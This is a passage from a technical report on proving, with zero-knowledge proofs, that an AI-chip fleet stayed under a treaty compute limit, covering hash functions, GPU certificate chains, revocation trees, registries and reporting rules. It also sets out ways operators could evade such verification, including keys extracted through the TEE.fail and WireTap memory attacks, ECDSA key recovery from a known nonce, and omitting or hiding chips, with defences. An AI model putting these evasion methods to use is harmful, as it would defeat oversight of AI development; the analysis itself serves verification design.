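Software errors are another risk with new hash functions. A Poseidon library for smart contracts produced the same digest for an input and for that input with a zero appended, according to releasealert.dev's *CVE-2026-32129*. Fixed-length log entries would avoid this fault.

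### Proof systems that work in bits

In August 2026, Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake announced that the foundation was abandoning work on Poseidon for use in Ethereum's base layer and turning to SHA or BLAKE, both conventional hash families. In *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, Ivezic (2026) attributes the change to faster proof systems, since nobody had published a practical break of a recommended full-round version of Poseidon. So far only the research plan has changed, and Ethereum's developers have not yet agreed on a replacement.

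The faster systems work in binary fields, those with $2^k$ elements, as Frigo and shelat's hashing circuit does. In these fields, XOR is addition, so it takes no multiplications, and AND takes one per bit. Only the additions modulo $2^{32}$ are still awkward, because of their carries. Benjamin Diamond and Jim Posen showed with their system Binius that these fields are useful in practice, and later systems borrow from it.

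In 2024 tests on one thread of a server processor, Frigo and shelat's system took 10.7 milliseconds to prove one block of SHA-256 and 286 milliseconds to prove 32 blocks. The main part of the 32-block proof took 228 milliseconds, compared with 498 milliseconds for Binius. At their more recent speed of about 4 milliseconds per block, proving the example's log would take eight hours on one thread.

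*Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) reports proving 42,000 SHA-256 blocks per second on one core of an Apple M4 Max, more than nine times the speed of Binius64, a successor to Binius. Flock can also prove hash chains, which a usage log requires. *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) reports 401,000 hashes per second on twelve M4 Max cores. The table applies these speeds to the example, except in the first two rows, which use the speed of the older signature circuit, circom-ECDSA, about 10,700 constraints per second.

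| Hash function and proof system | Time for 7.2 million entries | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 at circom-ECDSA's speed | 231 days | One core |
| Poseidon at circom-ECDSA's speed | 45 hours | One core |
| SHA-256 with Frigo and shelat's system | 8 hours | One thread |
| SHA-256 with Flock | 3 minutes | One core |
| SHA-256 with BinarySpartan | 18 seconds | Twelve cores |

These times were measured on different machines, and newer prime-field systems prove Poseidon much faster than circom-ECDSA's speed suggests. Prime-field methods for standard hashes have improved too. Kostrzewa, Klein and colleagues (2025) cut Keccak, the function behind SHA-3, from tens of thousands of constraints per permutation to under 4,000 when proving many permutations at once. Despite these caveats, an hourly log is now feasible with a standard hash.

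The fastest systems, Flock and BinarySpartan, are not ready for this use. Neither is advertised as zero-knowledge, so a designer would have to add masking to keep the readings hidden. Rothblum, one of Flock's designers, calls it a research prototype and advises against using it in production. Frigo and shelat's system is slower, but it is already zero-knowledge.

Rothblum also objects that a proof-friendly hash takes few constraints only in the field it was designed for, so choosing one ties the application to proof systems that use that field. This objection applies especially to chips. If an accelerator logged its usage with Poseidon over a 254-bit field, its operator would be tied to that field for the life of the chip. With a SHA-256 log, the operator could switch to a better proof system at any time.

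### Converting the log

As a compromise, the chip can log with SHA-256 or SHA-384, and the operator can commit to the same readings again under Poseidon. The operator proves once that the two logs match, and later proofs use the Poseidon copy.

In a prime-field circuit, the conversion computes both hashes for each entry, which takes 29,968 constraints. The whole fleet needs about 216 billion, less than 1 per cent more than checking the SHA-256 log alone. The copy therefore saves nothing if the operator uses each log only once. If the operator later has to prove a two-month or yearly total from the same entries, each further proof takes 1.7 billion constraints for hashing instead of 214 billion.

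A binary-field system would make the conversion much faster, but Poseidon over a prime field would then need a separate circuit. The prover would have to show that both circuits used the same readings, and Frigo and shelat's matching tags are one way to do this. They found that linking two fields becomes worthwhile once a message is longer than a few blocks, and each chip's log has 720 blocks.

The operator could avoid most of this linking by converting only the end readings. The binary-field proof would check the complete log and output one reading per chip, and the operator would commit to those readings with Poseidon. The 10,000 new hashes would take 2.4 million constraints, about as many as 82 blocks of SHA-256. The operator could no longer reuse hourly entries with little computation, but a regulator interested only in monthly totals wouldn't need that.

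Collision attacks matter more for these new Poseidon commitments, because the operator chooses everything that goes into them. But a break in Poseidon would be easier to repair, because the regulator could reject the commitments and ask for new ones made from the same signed SHA-256 logs with a different hash. If the chips themselves had used Poseidon, every chip would need new firmware and the old logs would no longer be reliable. To be able to convert the logs again, the operator would have to store the original entries, which at 16 bytes each come to about 115 megabytes a month for the whole fleet.

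## Whether the signing keys belong to genuine, unrevoked chips

A hash function protects a usage log only if a real chip signed the final digest. An operator could generate 10,000 key pairs on a laptop and use them to sign readings that show almost no work. The signatures and the proof would all verify. The regulator needs evidence that each public key matches a private key inside a genuine accelerator, and that the manufacturer has not withdrawn its approval of that key. Manufacturers already supply such evidence, but they supply it for customers who check a machine while it is running and don't need to hide which machine it is.

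### The chain above a GPU's key

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* describes the chain for the H100, which has five certificates.

| Certificate | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The root key itself | Its own stored copy |
| Model | Root key | Driver software |
| Provisioner | Model key | Driver software |
| Device identity | Provisioner key | GPU |
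| Attestation | The GPU's identity key | GPU |

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it measures certain security fuses and derives its attestation key from the results. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the reports.

According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the checking software rejects any GPU chain that doesn't have exactly five certificates. The chain for NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network processor has six, and the processor creates new versions of the last two each time it starts.

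The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise present a complete chain of false certificates. In a proof circuit, the regulator must likewise fix the root key as a public value, or the operator could prove that its keys descend from a root it had invented.

### Revocation checks

If a key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate. The verifier usually learns of this through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which IETF's *Lightweight OCSP Profile* (2026) describes as an alternative to downloading whole lists of revoked certificates. NVIDIA's *Releases* dates the OCSP service for H100 device certificates to July 2023.

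The verifier sends the certificate's serial number, and NVIDIA's server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The verifier can include a nonce to make sure that the answer is new. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* calls this real-time verification, although the sample answer it prints is valid for 24 hours. (The sample concerns a certificate for firmware values, not one for a chip.)

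An operator could save these signed answers at the end of each month and use them in its proof, but to get them, it would have to send NVIDIA the serial number of every chip. Checking a GPU's report with a local verifier, as Intel's attestation service can, doesn't avoid this, because that verifier still fetches certificate status from NVIDIA's service. An operator that wants to hide its fleet from the manufacturer, or from the manufacturer's government, would need another arrangement.

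### Checking the whole chain in the circuit

With in-circuit verification, the operator could include the certificates in the proof along with the readings. The root, model and provisioner certificates each cover many chips, so the regulator can check those outside the proof. The proof then has to check only two certificates per chip, plus a response showing the revocation status of the chip's identity certificate.

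The certificate that NVIDIA prints for its OCSP server is 635 bytes long, and hashing its 513 bytes of signed data takes five blocks of SHA-384. If the example fleet's certificates are about this size, each would take about 106 milliseconds to prove at the speeds estimated earlier for P-384 signatures and SHA-384. All 20,000 would take 35 minutes on one processor thread, and the 10,000 status answers would take about another 13. The certificates rarely change, so the operator could prove them once, commit to the public keys and reuse the commitments.

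Reading the certificates is harder than checking the signatures. They use the X.509 format, in which many fields vary in length, so the position of the public key depends on the lengths of the fields before it. In NVIDIA's sample, the serial number has 16 bytes but takes up 17, because X.509 puts a zero byte in front of any positive number whose first bit is 1. About half of all random serial numbers need this extra byte, which shifts the rest of the certificate by one byte. The circuit has to handle each possible layout without letting the operator choose a false one.

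Antoine Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues addressed this problem in 2016 with Cinderella, a system that proves facts about ordinary X.509 certificates without revealing the certificates. Users describe the expected certificate in a template, which a compiler turns into a circuit. Cinderella worked with RSA signatures, an older type than ECDSA, but its approach would also suit accelerators, since one manufacturer's certificates differ in only a few fields.

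Identity researchers have since brought such proofs to phones. Babel and Sedlmeir (2023), in *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs*, built a prototype that can hide a credential's chain of certificates, tie the credential to a phone's secure hardware and prove that the issuer hasn't revoked it. They argue that large pilot projects lacked all three features because each one required specialists to design new cryptography, whereas a general proof circuit only needs more constraints. They judged the prototype fast enough for phones.

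Frigo and shelat's newer system leaves the issuer's certificate outside the proof, so the verifier can see which authority issued a driving licence. This doesn't identify the holder, because millions of people share that issuer. The shared certificates in a GPU's certificate chain can stay outside the proof for the same reason, although they would reveal the GPU's model.

### A tree of accepted keys

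The regulator could instead check each certificate once, on an ordinary computer, when a chip joins the registry. It would put the accepted public keys in a Merkle tree and publish the root. The proof would then only have to show that each signing key is in the tree.

Thirteen levels of hashing have room for 8,192 keys, so 10,000 keys need fourteen levels, which have room for 16,384. Suppose a chip's key is at place 5,000, counting from zero. The operator hashes the key's digest with the one at place 5,001 to get the digest at place 2,500 on the next level. It hashes that with the digest at 2,501 to get the one at 1,250, then hashes that with the digest at 1,251 to get the one at 625. Since 625 is odd, its partner is on the left, at 624. The later places are 312, 156, 78, 39, 19, 9, 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the fourteenth hash gives the root.

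The fourteen partner digests make up the membership path. The circuit keeps them secret, along with a bit $b_j$ for each level that is 0 if the chip's branch is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. If $h_j$ is the digest so far and $g_j$ is its partner, then

$$\delta_j = b_j(g_j - h_j), \qquad h_{j+1} = \mathrm{Hash}(h_j + \delta_j,\; g_j - \delta_j).$$

The hash receives $(h_j, g_j)$ when $b_j = 0$ and $(g_j, h_j)$ when $b_j = 1$, so the regulator can't tell which key the path belongs to.

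With Poseidon, each path takes about 3,400 constraints, so the whole fleet needs 34 million, about as many as hashing 1,150 blocks with SHA-256. If the tree used SHA-256 instead, proving the paths with Frigo and shelat's proof system would take about 19 minutes on one thread. The objections to putting Poseidon in a chip are much weaker here, because the regulator could rebuild the tree with another hash in seconds.

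If the tree contains exactly the chips that must report, the operator doesn't need a separate path for each key. The circuit can rebuild the tree from all 10,000 keys with about 10,000 hashes instead of 140,000, which cuts the time for SHA-256 to about 80 seconds. If each chip signs a commitment that the regulator checks outside the proof, the regulator can look up the key in its own list.

Paths are most useful when the operator wants to hide its chips among many others. A manufacturer could publish one tree for every accelerator it had sold, and a tree of 4 million keys would need only 22 levels. Anonymous attestation credentials provide much the same anonymity without a tree. Either way, the proof shows only that the reporting chips are genuine, so it would not reveal any chips that failed to report.

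Firmware updates complicate the choice of key. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared data-centre designs, describes devices that derive some of their keys partly from their firmware. Updating the firmware changes those keys, so the old certificates are useless unless someone restores the old version. If an accelerator's attestation key changed this way, the regulator would have to replace it in the tree after each update. The regulator could instead put the chip's permanent identity key in the tree, but the circuit would then have to check the certificate that links that key to the current attestation key. For the example fleet, this check would add at most 18 minutes a month.

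### Proving that a key is not on a revocation list

A regulator that maintains the tree can revoke a key by removing it and publishing a new root. But if the manufacturer keeps the list of revoked keys, the operator has to prove, without revealing its keys, that none of them are on the list.

A chip can use a sorted Merkle tree to prove that its serial number has not been revoked. Suppose the manufacturer has revoked serial numbers 12, 40 and 77. Each entry in the tree contains a revoked number and the next one up, so one entry is $(40, 77)$. A chip with serial number 53 gives a membership path to this entry and proves that $40 < 53 < 77$. No revoked number lies between the two numbers in an entry, so 53 is not on the list. Entries at either end cover the numbers below 12 and above 77. With 1,000 revoked chips, the path is ten hashes long, and the two comparisons are small range proofs. The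 regulator must check that the manufacturer sorted the list correctly, or a revoked number could fall inside a gap and pass the check.

An accumulator is an alternative that compresses the whole list into one number. In one version, each chip has a prime number, and the manufacturer publishes

$$A = g^{P} \bmod N,$$

where $P$ is the product of the revoked chips' primes and $N$ is a large number whose factors nobody knows. An unrevoked chip's prime $x$ has no factor in common with $P$, so the operator can find whole numbers $a$ and $b$ such that $aP + bx = 1$. It then proves that it knows $a$ and $B = g^b$ satisfying

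$$A^a B^x = g.$$

If the revoked primes are 3 and 5, for example, then $P = 15$, and a chip with prime 7 can use $a = 1$ and $b = -2$, because $15 - 14 = 1$. A chip with prime 5 has no such numbers, because $15a$ and $5b$ are both divisible by 5 and can't add up to 1. The evidence stays short no matter how long the list is, but the operator has to update it after every revocation. Someone also has to generate $N$ without keeping its factors. At the scale of an accelerator fleet, a sorted tree is simpler and needs only a hash function.

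A published list also avoids having to ask NVIDIA about each chip. The IETF wiki shows an NVIDIA certificate for signing a network card's reference values. The certificate is valid for 15 years and includes addresses for status queries and a downloadable revocation list. If NVIDIA offered such a list for GPU identity certificates, anyone could convert it into a sorted tree.

### Keys revoked after the reporting period

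Suppose someone steals a chip's key on 10 March, the operator submits its March proof on 1 April, and the manufacturer discovers the theft in May. The status answer for 31 March was "good", and its signature is still valid. A proof that contains this answer shows only that the manufacturer had not revoked the certificate by 31 March.

The regulator therefore needs to know when the key stopped being trustworthy as well as when the manufacturer revoked it. The X.509 standard has an optional field for the first of these, the invalidity date. But NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results its attestation software returns, includes the reason for a revocation but no date of compromise. It also includes a warning for certificates that NVIDIA has put on hold, a suspension that the issuer can lift under X.509. A chip whose certificate is on hold on 31 March might be in good standing again by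 3 April, so the rules would have to specify which day counts.

A regulator could treat each monthly proof as provisional for a year or two. If the manufacturer reported during that time that keys had been compromised earlier, the operator would make a new proof for the affected months, counting each doubtful chip at $M$, as with a lost blinding factor. The operator would therefore have to keep its readings, signatures and blinding factors until the provisional period ended. An honest operator whose usage was close to the limit could be unable to make the new proof because someone else had stolen a key, so the law should let it show compliance with other evidence, such as an inspection.

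### Extracted keys

Revocation works only if someone discovers the compromise. If the operator secretly extracts the keys from its own chips, the certificates remain valid and the circuit accepts false readings signed with those keys. Verifying the certificate chain in the circuit or checking the keys against a tree of accepted keys won't detect this, because the keys came from genuine chips.

Suppose the fleet in the example did $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ units of work. The operator could run 772 chips at full speed all month, use their extracted keys to report no work, and bring the provable total under the limit. The zero-knowledge proof would also hide the individual readings from the regulator, who might otherwise ask why 772 chips in a busy data centre had supposedly done nothing.

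Several attacks published in 2025 extracted keys from trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas inside processors that confidential computing uses to protect data from whoever runs the computer. The attacks used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. Intel confirms that two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, can be used against the attestation keys of its SGX system. WireTap only observed encrypted memory, while Battering RAM altered memory addresses to read and write protected data.

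A later attack, TEE.fail, worked on newer DDR5 memory. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they obtained, in some cases, "secret attestation keys from fully updated machines in trusted status". *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) includes a description of the attack as cheap, simple and achievable in three minutes, although it also requires control of the operating system's kernel.

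TEE.fail exploited the fact that the same data always looks the same after encryption. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, the researchers matched encrypted values to known data and so recovered the random numbers used in signatures. In ECDSA, one such number is enough. Rearranging the signing equation gives

$$d = \frac{sk - e}{r} \bmod \ell,$$

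where $k$ is the random number, $e$ is the digest, $(r, s)$ is the signature and $d$ is the private key. If $\ell = 17$, $k = 3$, $e = 4$ and the signature is $(7, 13)$, for example, then $d = (39 - 4)/7 = 5$.

These keys belonged to Intel and AMD processors, not GPUs. But NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on the host processor, and SecurityWeek quotes the researchers' claim that their attack also "breaks GPU attestation". The Hacker News reports that an attacker could use the stolen keys to run AI workloads without the promised protection. This differs from signing a false counter reading with the GPU's own key, but any scheme that relied on a protected host processor to collect or add up the readings would be directly exposed.

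The manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, for which AMD released mitigations from December 2025. Cybersecurity Help reported that NVIDIA had acknowledged TEE.fail and was preparing a statement.

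That exclusion is defensible for cloud computing, because a customer can choose a provider with good physical security, but a compute limit has to work against the provider itself. NVIDIA's threat model for the H100 likewise excludes an attacker who opens the chip package, which *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* says is considered highly impractical. Opening 772 packages without ruining the chips would be a large project. But if the GPUs' own keys ever became as easy to extract as TEE.fail made the processors' keys, one technician could extract all 772 in under 39 hours.

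If keys have been extracted, the best defence is probably to inspect the chips' counters. An operator can use a stolen key to sign a false reading, but not to turn back the counter inside the chip. Because the counter is cumulative, the gap between its true value and the reported one remains in later months. An inspector could pick chips at random after the operator had committed to its readings, have the operator open only those commitments, and compare them with the counters. Checking 58 chips would give a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of the 772.

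Inspectors would have to connect the chip to their own computer, since the operator's software could use the stolen key to answer in the chip's place. The operator might also claim that those chips had failed, so it should have to keep failed chips for inspection. These checks would disclose the readings of 58 chips, a small loss of privacy compared with disclosing all 10,000. They would not catch an operator who had also altered the counter.

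### Control of the manufacturer's root

A manufacturer can generate a key pair in software, certify it as a genuine accelerator and give the private key to a favoured operator, all without extracting a key from a chip. Anyone who steals a signing key from higher up the certificate chain can do the same. For the security chips in its switch systems, NVIDIA keeps the root certificate authority and the one below it in central services, but each manufacturing site has its own authority that certifies devices. These sites are additional targets, although the manufacturer can revoke one site's authority without replacing the root.

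If the circuit accepts any key with a valid chain, someone who steals a provisioner key can replace the key of every chip in the fleet. With a tree, the regulator has already fixed the accepted keys, so the theft helps only with chips that join later. The Open Compute Project's draft makes a similar case for letting data-centre owners issue their own certificates. Owners have to trust the vendor's root when they receive a device, but a later compromise of that root doesn't affect the devices they have already certified.

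A domestic regulator might accept the remaining risk, since it can audit the manufacturer and punish fraud. Rival states have less reason to accept it. If an American operator had to prove its usage to China with NVIDIA chips, China would have to trust NVIDIA not to certify false keys, even under pressure from the US government. If a Chinese operator used the same chips, NVIDIA could revoke genuine ones and leave the operator unable to prove that it had complied.

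The Open Compute Project's draft would let one device hold certificates from several owners' roots and let the verifier choose which to use. Each treaty party could therefore certify the same chip under its own root. Engineers from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom wrote the draft, but it is unfinished and puts revocation out of scope. Among current products, NVIDIA's BlueField-3 has space for customers' certificate chains, but the separate security chips in NVIDIA's switch systems support only NVIDIA's certificates.

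A second certificate doesn't help if the manufacturer kept a copy of the private key. Caliptra, a security design that the draft uses as an example, can reduce this risk. It derives one of its keys from a factory secret and from random data that the owner may burn into fuses when the chip arrives. Someone who copied the factory secret would still lack the random data. In the draft, this is meant to protect an honest owner, but under a treaty the owner and the manufacturer might be working together, so an inspector from the other side would have to supply the random data and keep it secret. The inspector couldn't use this data to forge readings without also having the factory secret, but the operator would need assurance of that.

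Even this wouldn't expose a hidden circuit that signed whatever the manufacturer wanted. If two states each used only their own accelerators, both would face this problem, because each would have to rely on keys made by the other's industry. Unless inspectors can examine the chips, the private proof is no more trustworthy than the company that made them.

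## Whether the total covers every registered chip

An operator with genuine keys and a correct sum could still hide usage by leaving chips out of the total. In the worked example, a fleet that did $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ units of work could pass by omitting 1,667 average chips. The proof must therefore show that the total includes every registered chip exactly once. An operator can show this with fixed slots, a running total or one-time tags, and the choice affects what the regulator learns about the fleet.

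### A slot for every chip

The simplest circuit has one slot for each registry entry, in a fixed order, and each slot accepts only readings signed with that entry's key. The operator can't skip a chip, because the circuit adds up every slot. The operator also can't count an idle chip twice, because the chip's signature fails under any other key.

If the operator splits the fleet across 100 proofs of 100 chips each, the regulator also checks that the slot ranges don't overlap or leave gaps. A circuit with 16,384 slots leaves room for the example fleet to grow, as long as only the registry's keeper can mark a slot as empty.

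With this method, the regulator normally knows every key, so it also knows the fleet's size and capacity. This may be acceptable. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of chip ownership less sensitive than declarations of chip use. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

### A running total down a sorted list

The operator can instead process the chips one at a time, which suits folding because every step uses the same small circuit. The registry's keeper stores each serial number with the next higher one, as in the sorted revocation list described earlier. At each step, the circuit checks one chip's readings, adds its usage to a running total and moves to the next serial number. With three chips, numbered 12, 40 and 77, the steps might be as follows.

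| Registry entry | Usage | Running total | Next chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 40) | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| (40, 77) | 3 | 8 | 77 |
| (77, end) | 9 | 17 | None |

A Merkle path shows that each entry belongs to the registry. To leave out chip 40, the operator would need an entry (12, 77), which the registry doesn't contain. The operator also can't repeat chip 12, because after the first step the circuit accepts only chip 40. The circuit must start at the first entry and compare the total with $L$ only when it reaches the end.

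If the operator prefers another order, such as by data centre, it can commit to its own list of serial numbers $a_i$ and prove that this is a rearrangement of the registry's list $d_i$. After the operator has committed to its list, the circuit checks at a random $X$ that

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(X - a_i) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(X - d_i).$$

Suppose the registry lists chips 3, 5 and 8, and $X = 10$. The right-hand side is $7 \times 5 \times 2 = 70$. An operator that counted chip 5 twice and left out chip 8 would get $7 \times 5 \times 5 = 175$. For 10,000 chips and a 254-bit field, the probability that a false list would pass is below one in $2^{240}$.

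A regulator that sees only the registry's Merkle root learns no serial numbers. If the final proof has a constant size, the regulator need not learn the number of chips either. But the registry's keeper knows both, so this privacy is useful mainly when a neutral body keeps the registry and a rival state checks the proof.

### Tags that expose a borrowed chip

Suppose one registry covers every operator's chips without naming the owners, and each operator has to show readings from a set number of chips. An operator could borrow signed readings from a competitor's idle chips and leave out its own busy ones. No chip would appear twice in either operator's list, so the regulator would have to compare the two lists to find the fraud.

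One-time tags, described earlier for anonymous attestation, allow this comparison without identifying the chips. Each chip's registry entry contains a commitment to a secret number $k_i$, and for each reading the operator publishes

$$T_i = \mathrm{Hash}(k_i, \text{period}).$$

The circuit checks that the tag $T_i$ comes from the right $k_i$, so a chip that appears in two operators' reports produces the same tag in both. The number $k_i$ has to be secret, because a regulator that could compute the tags from public keys could match each tag to its chip. Private cryptocurrencies use similar tags to stop people from spending a hidden coin twice.

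Different tags prove that no chip was counted twice, but some chips may still be missing from the total. To check for missing chips, the regulator compares the number of tags with the number of chips in the registry. If the registry has 15,000 chips and two operators publish 10,000 and 5,000 tags, all different, no chip is missing. The regulator learns the size of each fleet but not which chips are in it, and it can't link tags from different months.

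If only 14,990 tags arrive, the regulator doesn't know whose chips are missing. Each operator should therefore keep a copy of its chips' secret numbers, so it can publish a broken chip's tag and accept a charge for that chip.

### Charging silent chips at their maximum

A broken chip can't sign an end reading. If the law required every signature, one failure would block the whole fleet's proof. But an operator could unplug its busiest chips on the last day to hide their usage if the law ignored missing readings. The regulator can avoid both problems by counting each chip with no signed end reading at $M$, as it would a chip whose blinding factor was lost.

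In a proof circuit, each slot contains a secret bit $b_i$, which is 1 if the chip reported. Let $v_i$ be 1 if both of the chip's signatures are valid and 0 otherwise. The constraints are

$$b_i(b_i - 1) = 0, \qquad b_i(1 - v_i) = 0, \qquad u_i = b_i(E_i - S_i) + (1 - b_i)M.$$

The operator can set $b_i = 1$ only if the signatures are valid, and the regulator doesn't learn how many chips didn't report. If the chips sign Pedersen commitments instead, the regulator sees which ones didn't report and adds $M \cdot G$ for each.

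The table shows the effect on the example fleet when the reporting chips average $8 \times 10^8$ units. All charges are in units of $10^{12}$ FLOP.

| Silent chips | Charge for reporting chips | Charge for silent chips | Total | Within $10^{13}$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8.000 \times 10^{12}$ | 0 | $8.000 \times 10^{12}$ | Yes |
| 1,116 | $7.107 \times 10^{12}$ | $2.893 \times 10^{12}$ | $9.9999 \times 10^{12}$ | Yes |
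| 1,117 | $7.106 \times 10^{12}$ | $2.895 \times 10^{12}$ | $1.0002 \times 10^{13}$ | No |
| 2,000 | $6.400 \times 10^{12}$ | $5.184 \times 10^{12}$ | $1.1584 \times 10^{13}$ | No |

The slack covers 1,116 silent chips, the same number as it covers when blinding factors are lost. An operator never gains by silencing a chip, and it loses most by silencing an idle one. If the operator that did $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ units of work unplugged 1,667 average chips, its total would rise to about $1.43 \times 10^{13}$.

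The same rule can make an honest operator appear to exceed the limit. Suppose a fire on the last day destroys a hall containing 2,000 chips. The fleet did at most $8 \times 10^{12}$ units of work, but the last row of the table puts its total above the limit. Operators close to the limit have less room for breakdowns. A fleet averaging $9.9 \times 10^8$ units per chip could have at most 62 silent chips, about 0.6 per cent of the fleet, without its total exceeding the limit.

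Daily signed readings would solve most of this problem. The regulator could take a broken chip's last reading and add $8.64 \times 10^7$ units, a full day's work, for each day since. The fire would then add at most $1.73 \times 10^{11}$ units to the total. An hourly log wouldn't help if the chip signed it only at the end of the month, because a destroyed chip can't sign the last digest.

If a silent chip starts reporting again, its next reading puts an upper limit on how much computation it did while silent. A chip that missed its end-of-March reading but reported at the end of April can't have done more in March than the difference between its end-of-February and end-of-April readings. If that difference is smaller than $M$, the operator could make a new March proof using it in place of $M$.

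A silent chip may not be broken, however. The operator in the example could send 1,116 chips to another company and still pass every month. The operator's total would cover anything those chips did, but the other company's would not. The circuit could also prove that no more than, say, 100 chips were silent, and the law could require the operator to present any chip that missed two months in a row.

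### The edges of the reporting period

The nonces described earlier stop an operator from replaying an old signed reading as this month's end reading, because the regulator publishes each nonce only when a reading is due. Under a treaty, each state could contribute part of the nonce, so each could be sure nobody knew it beforehand.

The operator also has to commit to its signed readings by a deadline, because a nonce doesn't prevent late readings. If the operator of the $1.2 \times 10^{13}$-unit fleet could take its start readings a week late, about $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ units would fall outside the month, and the remaining $9.2 \times 10^{12}$ would be under the limit. With a ten-minute deadline, the operator could hide at most $6 \times 10^9$ units of work across the whole fleet, or 0.06 per cent of the limit.

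A chip with its own clock could sign the time along with the reading, so it could take the reading at midnight even if its connection was down. But an operator who managed to set the clock forward could get an early reading signed as the end-of-month reading. A nonce doesn't depend on the clock, so signed time is more useful as an addition to the nonce than as a replacement for it.

Using each month's end reading as the next month's start reading closes the remaining gap. If $R_0$ to $R_{12}$ are a chip's readings over a year, then

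$$(R_1 - R_0) + (R_2 - R_1) + \dots + (R_{12} - R_{11}) = R_{12} - R_0.$$

The regulator requires each new proof to start from the commitments or digests that ended the last one. A late reading can then move work from one month to another, but can't leave it uncounted. If the operator takes a reading a week late, that week's work counts towards the month before. The deadline is still necessary, because an operator could otherwise shift work from a heavy month into a light one.

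### Chips bought, sold or repaired

A chip that changes hands needs a signed reading on the day of transfer. The same reading ends the seller's record and starts the buyer's, so neither can leave out work done in between. If the reading is missing, the regulator can split the chip's maximum usage for the month between seller and buyer according to how long each held it. For a sale after 12 days of a 30-day month, the seller is assigned $1.037 \times 10^9$ units and the buyer $1.555 \times 10^9$.

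If a chip is sold during the month, it correctly appears in both operators' reports, so the tags need an adjustment. The registry could number each chip's periods of ownership and include that number in the tag, so that the seller's and buyer's tags differ. The regulator would then expect one extra tag for each sale. It would learn how many chips were sold during the month, but not which ones.

Both parties to a chip transfer should have to report it, because a registry that relied on sellers alone could miss discrepancies between their records. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of exports to China. Epoch AI describes the pattern as consistent with smuggling.

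A chip that is switched off for repair keeps its reading, so the usual subtraction still works when it returns, unless the repair resets the counter. If the repairer replaces the chip, the registry has to retire the old key and add the new chip's key and factory reading. The old chip should stay on the registry until someone has confirmed that it was destroyed, or it could go on working elsewhere.

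### Chips absent from the registry

None of these methods can count a chip that the registry doesn't list. Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computation into the tasks of accounting for all use of known data centres and finding hidden clusters. A counter proof helps only with the first. An operator will choose whichever kind of cheating is least likely to be caught, so Baker and colleagues judge a whole system by its weakest part. Because small violations of both kinds could add up to a large one, they also suggest halving the threshold for each task.

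Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that seven included a registry of chip locations. One of the seven, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to declare clusters above a threshold, which Koopmanschap and Barten give as 16 H100s. Regulators would use supply-chain records to check that the declarations were complete.

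A registry could quickly cover much of the existing stock of chips, because the five largest US cloud companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. For new chips, Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of them from factory to destruction. They expect chips already sold to be harder to track, although inspectors might be able to trace many of them.

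Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with access to data centres could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They favour tracking chips over searching for secret buildings, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues make the same assumption in *Verification for International AI Governance* and conclude that the rules must cover small data centres too. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that states could after five years of serious effort.

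Counting servers is not enough to confirm that the registered chips are present. In a US case about servers allegedly diverted to China, prosecutors accuse the defendants of moving identification labels to substitute servers to mislead auditors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* notes that the charges are unproven. An inspector could ask each chip to sign a new nonce, which an empty replica couldn't do. But the replica might forward the nonce to the real chip abroad, so the inspector would need to connect to the chip directly or measure how quickly the reply arrived.

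### Accounting for all chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart also describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do, lets a verifier check the record, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. In the worked example, reaching $10^{25}$ FLOP takes at least 2.78 million chip-hours at full speed, and the fleet has 7.2 million chip-hours available each month. Counting silent chips at $M$ applies the same reasoning to counter readings.

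Independent measurements could reveal unregistered chips inside a known building. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing declared work with power use and other physical signals. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so 1,667 unregistered ones running at full load would add about 1.7 megawatts. A meter could record the extra power, but to recognise it as excess, the regulator would need a good estimate of how much power the declared work should use. Baker and colleagues expect such estimates to have substantial error margins.

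Cloud companies' billing records offer another check, since they already include chip-hours and power draw. But Ansari notes that each provider's records cover only its own customers and leave out chips that companies run for themselves.

### How large the undeclared stock might be

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures appear to be H100 equivalents rather than numbers of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

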